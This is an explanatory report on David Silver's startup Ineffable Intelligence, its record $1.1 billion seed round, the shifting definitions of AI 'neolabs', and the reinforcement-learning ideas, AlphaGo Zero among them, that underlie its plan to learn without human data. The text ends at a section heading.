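# Ineffable Intelligence and the funding of neolabs, 2025–2026

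## The April 2026 funding round and the terms needed to follow it

Ineffable Intelligence is an artificial-intelligence company in London. Its founder and chief executive, David Silver, led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind. The company wants to build what Silver calls a "superlearner", a system that would discover all knowledge from its own experience, without human data. On 27 April 2026 the company, which had no product, announced that it had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion. Muvija M of Reuters reported the deal as Europe's largest seed financing to date, and City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup* linked it to investors' growing appetite for "neolabs", startups in which leading researchers try to get beyond current AI models.

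Two American venture capital firms, Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed Venture Partners, led the round. A lead investor normally settles the price with the company, and the others then join on much the same terms. Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026) has the fullest list of the other investors: Google, the chipmaker Nvidia, six investment firms (DST Global, Index Ventures, EQT Ventures, BOND, Evantic Capital and Flying Fish), the Wellcome Trust (a British charitable foundation), and two British state bodies (the British Business Bank and the Sovereign AI Fund). Some "strategic angels", individuals who invest their own money, also took part.

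Wellcome is the only investor whose participation is in doubt. *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, which Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues wrote for EQT Ventures, itself an investor in the round, includes Wellcome. The British Business Bank left Wellcome out when it announced its own investment, but it introduced its list of investors with "including", so the two accounts don't conflict.

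The backers vary widely in size. Flying Fish, a Seattle firm that specialises in very young AI companies, manages less than $250 million, under a quarter of what Ineffable raised in this round. Evantic is about as new as Ineffable. Matt Miller founded it in 2025, according to Goodwin (2026), the law firm that advised several of the smaller investors. Few of the backers have disclosed how much they invested. The British Business Bank put in $20 million, and Quartz (2026) repeated a report in The Next Web that Nvidia's venture arm contributed at least $250 million.

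### Language models, pretraining and reinforcement learning

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. It takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. To produce an answer, the software picks a likely piece, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both work this way.

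Pretraining is the first and broadest stage in making such a model. The developer has the network predict what comes next in a vast, fixed body of mostly human-made text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's settings so that the true continuation would have scored slightly higher. Facts, grammar and computer code all help with prediction, so the network learns a good deal of each. In the second stage, which Kahn (2026) describes in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI*, human evaluators often rate the model's outputs, sometimes with just a thumbs up or thumbs down. Silver objects that pretraining depends on what people have written and the second stage on what they like.

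Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. A program, usually called an agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In the game of Go, the reward can be just 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no reward during the game. This makes it hard to work out which of the hundred-odd moves deserved the credit.

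According to WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, developers already use reinforcement learning to shape chatbots with human feedback and, more recently, to make LLMs better at mathematics and programming. Ineffable differs because it plans to use reinforcement learning without pretraining.

### What the $5.1 billion figure means

A seed round is a company's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors. Until recently these rounds were small, as the name suggests. The French AI company Mistral set the European record in 2023 by raising €105 million, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. Seven weeks before Ineffable announced its round, Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), a Paris startup,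 had raised $1.03 billion, about $70 million less than Ineffable raised. Larger seed rounds exist outside Europe.

"First round" is also a slightly loose description. Huang and Lin use it in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sequoia's announcement of the deal, but Flying Fish had already invested in the company four months earlier.

Investors can quote a company's value before or after their money goes in. The pre-money valuation is the value that buyers and sellers agree on for the company as it stands, and the post-money valuation adds the new cash. Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) gives $5.1 billion as the post-money figure, and Cooley is the law firm that acted for Ineffable on the deal. So:

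- Pre-money valuation: $5.1 billion − $1.1 billion = $4.0 billion
- Share of the company sold: $1.1 billion ÷ $5.1 billion ≈ 21.6%

The first line matches what the Financial Times heard during the negotiations. According to The Decoder's summary of the FT report, the round would value the company at roughly $4 billion before the new investment.

Suppose, using invented share numbers, that Ineffable had 40 million shares and the investors bought 11 million new ones at $100 each. The company would then have 51 million shares, worth $5.1 billion at that price. The investors would hold 11 million of the 51 million, or 21.6%, and the existing shareholders would hold 78.4%. A different starting number of shares would change the price per share but not the percentages.

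This assumes that all the money bought new shares at a single price. If an existing shareholder sold some shares in the round, the investors would still own 21.6%, but less of the $1.1 billion would have reached the company, and the pre-money value would have been above $4.0 billion. If some of the $1.1 billion went in earlier at a lower price, as Flying Fish's first cheque might have, the investors would own slightly more than 21.6%. CorpSignals' business-data page *Ineffable Intelligence Ltd* lists company filings that record new shares on 12 March, 7 April and 8 May 2026. That fits a sale of new shares in several lots, but companies also issue shares to staff, and the dates alone aren't enough to tell the two apart.

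Mixing pre-money and post-money valuations badly distorts comparisons between labs. Bloomberg put AMI's valuation at $3.5 billion, not counting the money raised. Ineffable's $5.1 billion valuation is 46% higher than that figure, but only about 13% higher than AMI's post-money valuation of $4.53 billion, which includes the $1.03 billion AMI raised.

A company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. Ineffable's $5.1 billion valuation is based on what a small group of buyers agreed to pay for about a fifth of the company at one moment. Nobody offered that sum for the whole company, and Ineffable doesn't have that much to spend. The figure wasn't based on sales either, since the company had nothing to sell. The calculation also treats all shares as equal, but venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before ordinary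 shareholders if the company later sells for little. If Ineffable's investors hold such shares, the founder's and employees' shares are worth less than the headline price implies. The valuation is some evidence of what the buyers expected or hoped for, because they paid real money and will, roughly speaking, make a loss if the company turns out to be worth less than $5.1 billion. It is very weak evidence about whether the technology works.

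The deal was in dollars, and British outlets converted the $1.1 billion to sterling at different rates. City AM gave £880 million, which implies $1.25 to the pound, while UKTN's *Ineffable Intelligence secures £814m seed round* implies about $1.35. UKTN used the same rate to convert the British Business Bank's $20 million stake to £14.8 million. Symcox (2026), in *UK’s Ineffable Intelligence raises largest European seed round in history*, gave that stake as £15 million; at City AM's rate it would have been £16 million. So £814 million is probably the better figure, although this inference rests on press conversions, not the official rate for 27 April.

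### Silver and the company's first year

Silver was born in 1976 and studied at Cambridge, where he was friends with Demis Hassabis, later a cofounder of DeepMind. He co-founded a video games company, Elixir Studios, then went to the University of Alberta for a doctorate on computer Go under Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He advised DeepMind from its first year, 2010, and joined full-time in 2013. He led its work on AlphaGo, which in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaZero then reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, and its successor MuZero did so without being given the rules. He also worked on AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, and on AlphaProof, which solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Kahn adds that Silver co-wrote the 2023 paper that introduced Google's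 Gemini models, so he has worked on LLMs himself, though he is sceptical of them. He remains a professor at University College London.

He told WIRED that he left DeepMind only because he wanted an elite lab focused entirely on reinforcement learning, "not just a corner of another place dedicated to LLMs".

Records at Companies House, the British business registry, show that Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and investor, set up the company on 19 November 2025 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). Silver, who had been on sabbatical from DeepMind, became a director on 16 January 2026. A month later Rose was no longer a "person with significant control", the registry's term for someone who holds, in most cases, more than a quarter of a company's shares or votes. He stepped down as a director in July. A company spokesperson told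 Kahn that Rose was a friend who helped get things running, and that Silver does not consider him a cofounder.

Flying Fish's first cheque also came very early. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, dated it to four months before the April announcement, around the turn of the year and possibly before Silver held any formal post at the company. Heather Gorham, then at Flying Fish, made the first approach. According to GeekWire, she contacted Silver after he published "The Era of Experience", a 2025 paper with Sutton that argued for learning from experience over human data. Kahn dates the approach to early 2024 but cites GeekWire, so the later date seems more likely. Flying Fish's cheque for the April round was the largest in its ten-year history, and the firm had to set up a separate fund to cover much of it.

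On 16 June, Google Cloud (2026) announced that the company had picked it as its preferred supplier of computing power. In September, six people updated their LinkedIn profiles to say they were cofounders of Ineffable. The company confirmed this to Kahn but declined to say more.

| Name | Background | Work at Ineffable |
|---|---|---|
| Junhyuk Oh | DeepMind; led reinforcement learning on AlphaStar | Runs reinforcement learning |
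| Wojciech Czarnecki | DeepMind; AlphaStar, and teams of agents that cooperate or compete | Oversees the science team |
| Chris Apps | DeepMind; managed large research programmes, AlphaStar among them | Leads "mission acceleration" |
| Lasse Espeholt | DeepMind; helped build Google's MetNet weather models | Computing, infrastructure and engineering strategy |
| Alexandre Laterre | Head of research at InstaDeep, a London AI company | Oversees research engineering |
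| Heather Gorham | Partner at Flying Fish | Computing, fundraising and operations |

Constantin (2026) points out in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* that none of the six founded the company in the ordinary sense, and reads the hires as an attempt to rebuild a particular DeepMind team from the years before Gemini. That reading fits Oh, Czarnecki and Apps, who all worked on AlphaStar with Silver, better than it fits the other three. Oh's appointment may be the best clue to the company's research plans. In 2025 he was among the first to use AI to discover new reinforcement-learning algorithms, and Kahn infers that Ineffable will try to automate part of its own research in the same way, though the company has not confirmed this.

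Silver has also promised to give away everything he makes from his shares through Founders Pledge, a charity that signs up entrepreneurs to donate part of what they earn from their companies. Tech.eu called it the largest pledge in the charity's history and expected it to reach "multiple billions". If the new investors hold 21.6%, Silver can have at most the other 78.4%, which is worth $4.0 billion on paper at the round's price. The CorpSignals page, from about May 2026, lists a single owner with 75% or more, resident in Britain and presumably Silver, but that entry may date from before the round. Because he pledged the proceeds rather than the shares themselves, charities get nothing until he sells some or the company pays out.

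News outlets reported no further funding round, no product and no further senior hires between September and early December 2026. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, a forecast from the summer of 2026, found no papers, benchmark results or demonstrations. Its median date for a first public result was February 2028, with an 80% interval from February 2027 to June 2030. FutureSearch reasoned that new training environments take a year or two to mature and that Silver likes a single big reveal. That is sensible enough, but it is an outsider's guess, because the company has published no timetable.

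## What makes a company a neolab

Soon after Silver left DeepMind, *AI Is Going Back to the Lab* cited Ineffable as a clear example of a "NeoLab", a research company with eager investors and no product. The term was only a few months old, and people who use it have never fully agreed on which companies it covers.

### Where the word came from

On 11 November 2025 the technology news site The Information reported a flurry of investment in "neolabs", by which it meant startups that hoped to profit from research directions they said OpenAI and Anthropic may have missed. Its examples were Isara, which works on AI agents; Humans&, which builds AI to help people work together; and a lab cofounded by Richard Socher of the search company You.com. The next day, a video programme from The Information reported that the group had raised a total of $2.5 billion.

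Latent Space's *The Agent Labs Thesis*, an essay in a newsletter for AI engineers, credits the reporter Stephanie Palazzolo with coining the word "neolab" and the venture capitalist Deedy Das with spreading it. The credit is probably right, although Palazzolo did not claim it in a follow-up column for The Information, where she wrote only of research-focused labs "dubbed neolabs". The companies are older than the name. In February 2025, The Information had already noted that investors were valuing two labs on something other than revenue. They were Safe Superintelligence (SSI), cofounded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati had just announced in a very vague blog post.

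Some early readers misunderstood the term. In *Neolabs*, Perez (2025) took it for the name of a single secretive startup worth more than $10 billion.

The word reached a wider public in January 2026 through a Wall Street Journal article by Kate Clark, which Low (2026) reprinted in *Billion-Dollar AI Startups With No Products, No Revenues, Eager Investors*. Clark described neolabs as startups that put long-term research and new AI models ahead of immediate profits. She wrote that, until recently, universities and corporate laboratories did the most ambitious AI research, while startups looked for ways to sell the results. Now investors were paying for the research itself. McIntyre (2026), in *Billion-Dollar AI Unicorns With No Revenue or Products*, quoted Clark's definition and treated the valuations as possible evidence of a bubble. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a ruder term, "virgin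 unicorns", for startups worth at least $1 billion that have no product, and GeekWire took the title of *The Virgin Unicorns* from it.

### What the definitions require

Several definitions of "neolab" were in circulation by the time City AM applied the word to Ineffable in April, and venture firms soon added more. Radical Ventures, a Canadian firm that specialises in AI, describes neolabs as startups that focus on long-term technical breakthroughs, usually with founders from leading companies or universities. In *The Rise of Neolabs and The Talent Squeeze*, its head of talent, Likomanova, compares them to privately funded research institutions. In May, Das defined a neolab as a startup without revenue at scale that works on long-term AI breakthroughs, usually at a valuation above $1 billion, and counted 63 of them in a post that AI Will (2026) passed on. The American firm NEA followed in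 June with its own definition in *The Neolab Wild West* (Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026). Radical and NEA both end their essays by inviting neolab founders to get in touch, so their definitions also advertise for the kind of company they want to fund.

| Definition | Researchers as founders | Money before product or revenue | Long-term research | Method the leading labs neglect | General intelligence as the goal |
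|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Information | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Research, with no time span | Yes, by the labs' own account | Not mentioned |
| Clark, via Low | Not mentioned | Profits come later | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| City AM | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Beyond current models" | More advanced AI |
| Likomanova | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
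| Das, via AI Will | Not mentioned | No revenue at scale | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Radical Ventures | Typically | Not mentioned | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Joshi and colleagues | Not mentioned | Yes | Research comes first | Not mentioned | No, a single field |

The trait neolabs come closest to sharing is that they put research ahead of sales. Pursuing general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, is a poor test of whether a company is a neolab. By Radical Ventures' count, neolabs have raised more than $40 billion, of which only $15 billion went to those pursuing general intelligence. A high valuation isn't a requirement either, since Das says only that neolabs "usually" have one, and Clark's examples include Inception, which had raised just $50 million.

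Pursuing a neglected method seems a more promising criterion, but it depends heavily on what founders say about their rivals. Radical lists recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design better AI systems, among the neolabs' distinctive routes. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have both said publicly that they want to automate AI research. A startup may well have a better idea for how to do this, but it can't claim that the leading labs overlooked the goal.

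NEA's definition differs from the others. Joshi and colleagues define a neolab as a research-first company with three assets in one field: a body of training material that outsiders can't easily assemble, an environment where it trains its models by reinforcement learning, and a verifier. The verifier is a dependable check on whether an answer is right, such as a laboratory measurement of how tightly a molecule binds to its target. Ineffable, one of the best-known neolabs, would not qualify, because it wants neither a stock of human data nor a single field. The definition therefore describes a different group, specialised AI companies that NEA thinks a larger firm might buy.

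### Neolabs and their neighbours

Of the companies that resemble neolabs, the leading labs are the easiest to tell apart from them today, though they were once much like neolabs themselves. Researchers founded OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and investors backed both long before either had much to sell. Likomanova says that between 2018 and 2022 OpenAI operated much as neolabs do now, until ChatGPT turned it into a product company. So "neolab" describes a stage in a company's development as much as a type of company, and a good definition has to allow for companies that stop being neolabs.

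Latent Space disliked the word "neolab", arguing that being new is not a business plan, and proposed dividing companies into "model labs" and "agent labs" instead. Model labs mainly research and sell models. Agent labs mainly research and sell agents, programs that use a language model, often another company's, to carry out a job in several steps. Agent labs tend to start with a product and work on a model later, while model labs tend to do the reverse. Cursor, an agent lab that makes a tool for programmers, started by adapting an existing code editor, spent two years learning what users needed, and only then worked on a model. Magic, Latent Space's example of the neolab approach, raised $100 million to develop a model that could handle very long inputs. The order of work matters more than whether a company works on agents, since Isara, one of The Information's first neolabs, was itself an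 agent startup.

Discovery Loop is harder to classify. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, founded it with other former senior Google staff to speed up science with AI. In December 2026 AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* relayed a Financial Times report that it had raised $1.2 billion in seed funding. Its founders and funding are typical of a neolab, but FutureSearch expects it to coordinate other firms' models instead of building its own, at least at first, and complains that the category "conflates two different kinds of company". FutureSearch also thinks Discovery Loop will probably want its own models eventually, because a system that automates machine-learning research can train models too.

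Some AI companies serve one field. Periodic Labs launched in September 2025 with $300 million to automate scientific research, and Clark counts it as a neolab. NEA's essay describes Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, as a laboratory that builds large models for biology. The most useful test is whether such a company seeks an advance in AI or in its field. An AI system that could plan and run its own experiments would be an advance in AI, whatever material it discovered first. Isomorphic builds models in order to develop medicines. It also came out of Alphabet and was never an independent startup. The distinction is blurry, because Isomorphic needs better models to get better drugs, and a reasonable person could put both companies in the same category.

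A company can be a neolab even if its subject is narrow. Prior Labs, for example, did AI research in building TabPFN, a model for data in tables, which general language models handle less well. In May 2026 the German software company SAP bought Prior Labs and committed more than €1 billion to the deal. Prior Labs is left out of a current list of neolabs because it now belongs to a large company and is no longer funded by venture capital.

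### Borderline cases and a working definition

A definition of a neolab shouldn't mention method, because outsiders can't check the method of SSI, the most famous neolab. By FutureSearch's count, SSI had raised about $8 billion by late 2026, and it had still released nothing. When asked about the plan on a podcast in November 2025, Sutskever said only that some ideas seemed promising and worth investigating. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the leading labs neglect those ideas, or whether the ideas involve language models. Yet Radical Ventures begins its history of neolabs with SSI, and Latent Space had SSI on its list within days of the word's appearance.

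Thinking Machines and Reflection AI pose another difficulty because both have now released products. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in 2025 before it had a product. It has since released Tinker, a service for adapting existing models, and a large language model called Inkling. Reflection raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build a model that anyone could download, and released the first version, Beam 1.0, a year later. Neither model is near the top. Inkling started thirteenth on the index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Beam scored 30 when fifth place required 54. It would be strange if releasing a mediocre model stopped a lab from being a neolab. The condition about products therefore has to apply to the time of the first investment, and something else has to mark the end of the stage. Das's "revenue at scale" is the best candidate, though he gives no threshold.

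Revenue also disqualifies Mistral, the French maker of language models. It would have qualified in 2023, because its founders were researchers and it had money before it had a product, but by 2026 it was an established seller of language models. Likomanova counts Mistral as a neolab but calls Cohere, a Canadian company that also sells language models to businesses, a "later-stage" frontier company. It's hard to see why only Cohere should have left the category. Radical is an investor in Cohere, which may partly explain the more flattering label.

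NEA's directory of 86 labs is wider still. It includes Anthropic and DeepMind, which the accompanying essay treats as the opposite of neolabs because they are "frontier generalists" that work across every field. Joshi and colleagues probably compiled a list of AI research labs in general and published it under a title containing "neolab". Counting all 86 as neolabs would badly distort the total value of the group, because by NEA's figures frontier generalists account for 93.6% of the combined value of AI research labs.

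Judging by these cases, a neolab is a startup that was founded by researchers, pursues a long-term advance in AI, and raised money from investors before it had a product. It stops being one when another company buys it or when it has a large business to support it. What counts as "long-term" is partly a matter of judgement, and what counts as "large" is even more so. But an outsider can usually check these conditions from public information, which isn't true of a secret method or a sincere ambition to build general intelligence.

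### "Neolab" does not mean "non-LLM"

None of the three conditions involves large language models, so a company can be a neolab without having given up on them. City AM introduced Ineffable as one of a new generation of labs "beyond large language models" and explained neolabs as startups that aim to get past current models. Both descriptions fit Ineffable, which makes them easy to confuse, but sorting companies by each one separately gives different groups.

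| Company | Neolab in late 2026? | Works mainly with language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | Yes | No |
| Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) | Yes | No |
| Safe Superintelligence | Yes | Undisclosed |
| Thinking Machines | Yes | Yes |
| Reflection AI | Yes | Yes |
| Inception | Yes | Yes, of an unusual kind |
| Discovery Loop | Probably | Probably, other companies' |
| Anthropic | No, a leading lab | Yes |
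| Mistral | No, an established business | Yes |
| Prior Labs | No, part of SAP | No |
| Isomorphic Labs | No, part of Alphabet | No |

The leading labs don't fit neatly into the last column either. DeepMind makes Gemini, but years before anyone spoke of neolabs, it also produced Silver's AlphaZero, which used no language model.

Even the term "non-LLM" is unclear. Most language models generate text one piece at a time. Inception's language model instead uses diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole block of text at once and then refines it over several passes. Ineffable makes a larger and different change, to what the system learns from. "Beyond LLMs" could refer to either change. Radical's classification has a similar weakness. It groups Reflection with Ineffable under reinforcement learning, although Reflection's first release was a language model and Ineffable wants to do without pretraining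 on human text.

The confusion matters when people infer investors' beliefs from funding totals. FutureSearch argues that anyone who backs neolabs must expect LLMs to plateau, since otherwise OpenAI and Anthropic will automate their own research and outpace every challenger. That is a fair explanation for investing in AMI, whose cofounder Yann LeCun has said that human-level AI won't come from LLMs. It fits Reflection less well, because an investor could expect LLMs to keep improving for years and still think that many customers will want one they can download and run themselves. The $2 billion that Reflection raised in 2025 therefore counts as neolab funding but isn't evidence that its investors expected LLMs to plateau.

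## How Ineffable plans to learn without human data, and whether the argument holds

Ineffable has published no research, but outsiders can examine its technical approach in some detail. Silver tested the same idea on board games at DeepMind, and he and Sutton published the general argument in 2025. Sequoia's case for the company relies particularly on AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go without seeing any human games.

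### States, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent's state is its situation at each step, and every action brings a reward and a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each one. For example, an agent in a maze might turn left at one junction 70% of the time and right 30%. The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of its rewards with later ones discounted. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps later counts for about 0.37.

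The value of a state, v(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy. Good value estimates let the agent judge its progress before a long task ends. If an action earns reward r and leads to state s′, then on average v(s) should equal r + γv(s′). Suppose the agent estimates the current state's value at 0.5 and the next state's at 0.8, receives no reward, and γ is 0.9. Then r + γv(s′) is 0.72, so training moves the estimate for the current state from 0.5 towards 0.72. Using one estimate to correct another in this way is called bootstrapping.

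The designer's choice of reward determines what the agent learns. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, receives a reward of −1 for each step of a proof, so training favours short proofs (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*).

### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing against itself (self-play). AlphaGo Zero skipped the human stage and began with random moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues published the method in 2017 in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

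The system uses a single neural network. Its input is the current position, the seven positions before it, and whose turn it is. It outputs p, a probability for each of the 362 possible moves (361 points on the board, plus passing), and v, a forecast of the result from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

Before each move the program searches ahead by running 1,600 simulations, each of which follows one line of play from the current position. For every move it considers, the program stores the number of visits N, the average value Q of the positions that followed, and the network's initial probability P. At each point in a simulation it takes the move with the highest Q + U, where

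U = c × P × √(visits to all moves from this position) ÷ (1 + N)

and c is a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. Take c = 1 and a position with 100 visits so far. A favourite move with P = 0.5, N = 60 and Q = 0.10 scores 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18. A neglected move with P = 0.1, N = 5 and Q = 0.05 scores 0.05 + 0.17 = 0.22, so the search tries the neglected move next. As its visits mount up, U shrinks, and the move has to earn further attention through Q.

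When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program averages that forecast into the Q of every move on the path to that position. After 1,600 simulations, the program turns the visit counts into a second set of move probabilities, π. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it plays moves in proportion to their visits, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the most visited move.

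At the end of the game the rules of Go settle the winner, z, which is 1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. Each position in the game now has a π and a z attached, and training adjusts the network's settings θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises bad forecasts. If the network gave v = 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is 0.8² = 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities p match the search's probabilities π. The third discourages extreme settings, and its c is a very small constant, different from the earlier c.

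The method works because π, which comes from a search that looks ahead, is usually better than p, which the network produces from the current position alone. Training the network to match π gives it some of the benefit of looking ahead, and the next search then starts from a better network. The rules of the game determine the winner z. Without z, the network would be trained only to match targets based on its own predictions.

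In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. After three hours it was capturing stones greedily, like a human beginner, and by 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals. It overtook the version that beat Lee Sedol after 36 hours, and after 72 it beat that version 100–0. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored previously unknown variants. It learned "ladders", a type of capture that can run across the whole board, only much later in training, although human beginners meet them in their first lessons.

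Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design purely to imitate human players. It correctly predicted 54% of professionals' moves, against 49% for the self-play network, and was the stronger player at first, but within 24 hours the self-play network was beating it. This is good evidence that self-play beats pure imitation in Go, but it doesn't test the more interesting case of a program that starts from human games and then improves by self-play.

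### Where the Elo points came from

Huang and Lin make a much stronger claim about the result. In explaining why Sequoia invested, they write that removing human pretraining and learning purely through self-play raised the system's Elo rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. The gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts the score between them.

Both numbers are right. The 3,700 is the rating of AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, and the 5,000 is the rating of an AlphaGo Zero that trained for 40 days with a network twice as deep. But a good deal changed between the two besides the human data, and Huang and Lin leave out AlphaGo Master, which came in between. Master started from human games and still reached a rating of 4,858, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. It appears between the other two in the chart that DeepMind (2017) published with the result.

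| Program | Elo | Started from human games | Handcrafted features and rollouts | New network, search and training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Yes | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 5,185 | No | No | Yes |

Handcrafted features are facts about the position that programmers chose to supply, and rollouts are quick, crude games that the program plays to the end to help judge a position. Master kept both but otherwise had the same type of network and the same learning and search algorithms as Zero, so it is a much fairer comparison with Zero than Lee is. Master, which used human games, was already 1,119 points above Lee, or 77% of the 1,446-point gap between Lee and Zero.

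A separate experiment suggests where many of those points came from. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of self-play games. Switching to a more modern type of network added over 600 Elo, and merging the older design's two networks into one added about 600 more. These gains don't translate exactly into the table's ratings because the test conditions differed, but they are about the right size to explain the jump from Lee to Master.

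That leaves 327 points between Master and Zero. On the standard Elo formula, a player who is d points ahead can expect to score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

which gives 87% for a gap of 327. Silver and colleagues print the formula with e in place of 10, but they also write that a 200-point gap means a 75% chance of winning, and only the base-10 version gives roughly that. The two programs then played a match of 100 games at a much slower pace, and Zero won 89 of them, very close to the prediction.

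An 87% score shows that Zero was clearly stronger than Master, but even this gap doesn't isolate the harm done by human data. Zero dropped the handcrafted features and the rollouts along with the human games, and any of the three could have been holding Master back. Zero may also have trained for longer, since the description of Master gives no training time. The result does establish that human games were unnecessary for superhuman Go, which was a surprise. It is much less certain that they were a handicap, and Sequoia's figure makes the handicap look more than four times as large as the best available comparison does.

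### What Ineffable has disclosed

Silver's investors describe the superlearner in more detail than he does. According to Huang and Lin, it will learn from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". Sriramagiri and colleagues write that it will begin with elementary motor skills, which suggests it will control some kind of simulated body. They hope it will go on to rediscover language, science and mathematics, and then surpass them.

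Silver told WIRED that he plans to put agents inside simulations, where they would learn to achieve goals and collaborate, but he was guarded about what the simulations would look like. His hiring fits the plan, since Kahn reports that Czarnecki worked at DeepMind on agents that learned to play capture the flag in teams in the three-dimensional video game *Quake III Arena*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company will run its training on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in Google's data centres.

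Ineffable hasn't disclosed what the simulated worlds contain, what the agents get rewarded for, how large the system will be, how it would learn to understand a human language, or when it would first interact with the real world. The rewards are the most serious omission, because someone has to choose them in an open-ended world, whereas in Go they follow from the rules.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is still the best guide to Silver's thinking. It predicts that future agents will differ from today's chatbots in four ways. They would learn continuously over months or years, instead of in short conversations. They would act on the world through sensors, software and machines as well as through text. Their rewards would come from measurable consequences, such as a patient's resting heart rate or the strength of a new material, rather than from a person's judgment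 of the action beforehand. And they would reason in whatever way worked best, which might not resemble human thought.

Their treatment of rewards is the most concrete part. If a user asked for help getting fit, a neural network would turn the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's later satisfaction or complaints would adjust the formula. In this way, they write, "a small amount of human data may facilitate a large amount of autonomous learning".

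Ineffable's plan differs from the paper in two ways. The paper predicts agents that learn "predominantly" from experience, and its examples include AlphaProof and a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, both of which started from human text. Ineffable goes further and wants to use no human data at all. The paper also predicts that agents will learn from the real world, and describes learning in simulators as an earlier era that language models overtook. Ineffable is returning to simulators, at least at first. Someone persuaded by the paper would therefore still need separate arguments for excluding human data and for starting in simulators before backing the company.

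### Learning how to learn

A second line of research may matter as much to Ineffable as AlphaGo Zero. Human researchers wrote AlphaGo Zero's learning rule, but Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), a DeepMind team that included Silver, had a computer discover one. They replaced the hand-written loss formula with a second neural network, the meta-network, whose output was random at first. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, used that output to learn. The researchers calculated how small changes to the meta-network would have altered the agents' performance, made the changes that improved it, and repeated the process many times.

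The resulting rule, DiscoRL, came in two versions. The team trained Disco57 on 57 Atari video games and tested it on two other collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30, without further adjustment. They then added those collections to the training set to make Disco103, and tested both versions on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Across the benchmarks, DiscoRL matched or beat the best human-designed rules, and it improved as the training environments grew in number and variety. The agents also learned to predict things that nobody had specified, such as when a large reward was coming.

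The idea goes back to *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), whose authors included Oh, Czarnecki and Silver, all now at Ineffable. In that work, a computer worked out both what an agent should predict and how it should bootstrap. The paper suggested that if the approach succeeded, researchers could stop designing algorithms by hand and concentrate on building a good set of environments. Ineffable seems to be doing something similar, since its main product for now is simulated worlds.

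DiscoRL is progress towards that goal, but only the learning rule carried over to the new games. A new agent in NetHack still had to learn the game from scratch. The result is weak evidence that an agent's skills or knowledge would also carry over, and every environment in the study was a game or a simulation.

### The argument in four premises

Silver has not laid out his case step by step, but his paper, his interview with WIRED and his investors' accounts suggest something like this:

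1. Human data limits what a model can discover.
2. Experience has no such limit.
3. Simulations can be rich enough to supply that experience.
4. What an agent learns in simulation will carry over to the real world.

Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* compresses the whole thesis into the claim that "the ceiling on intelligence is human knowledge itself".

### Whether human data sets a ceiling

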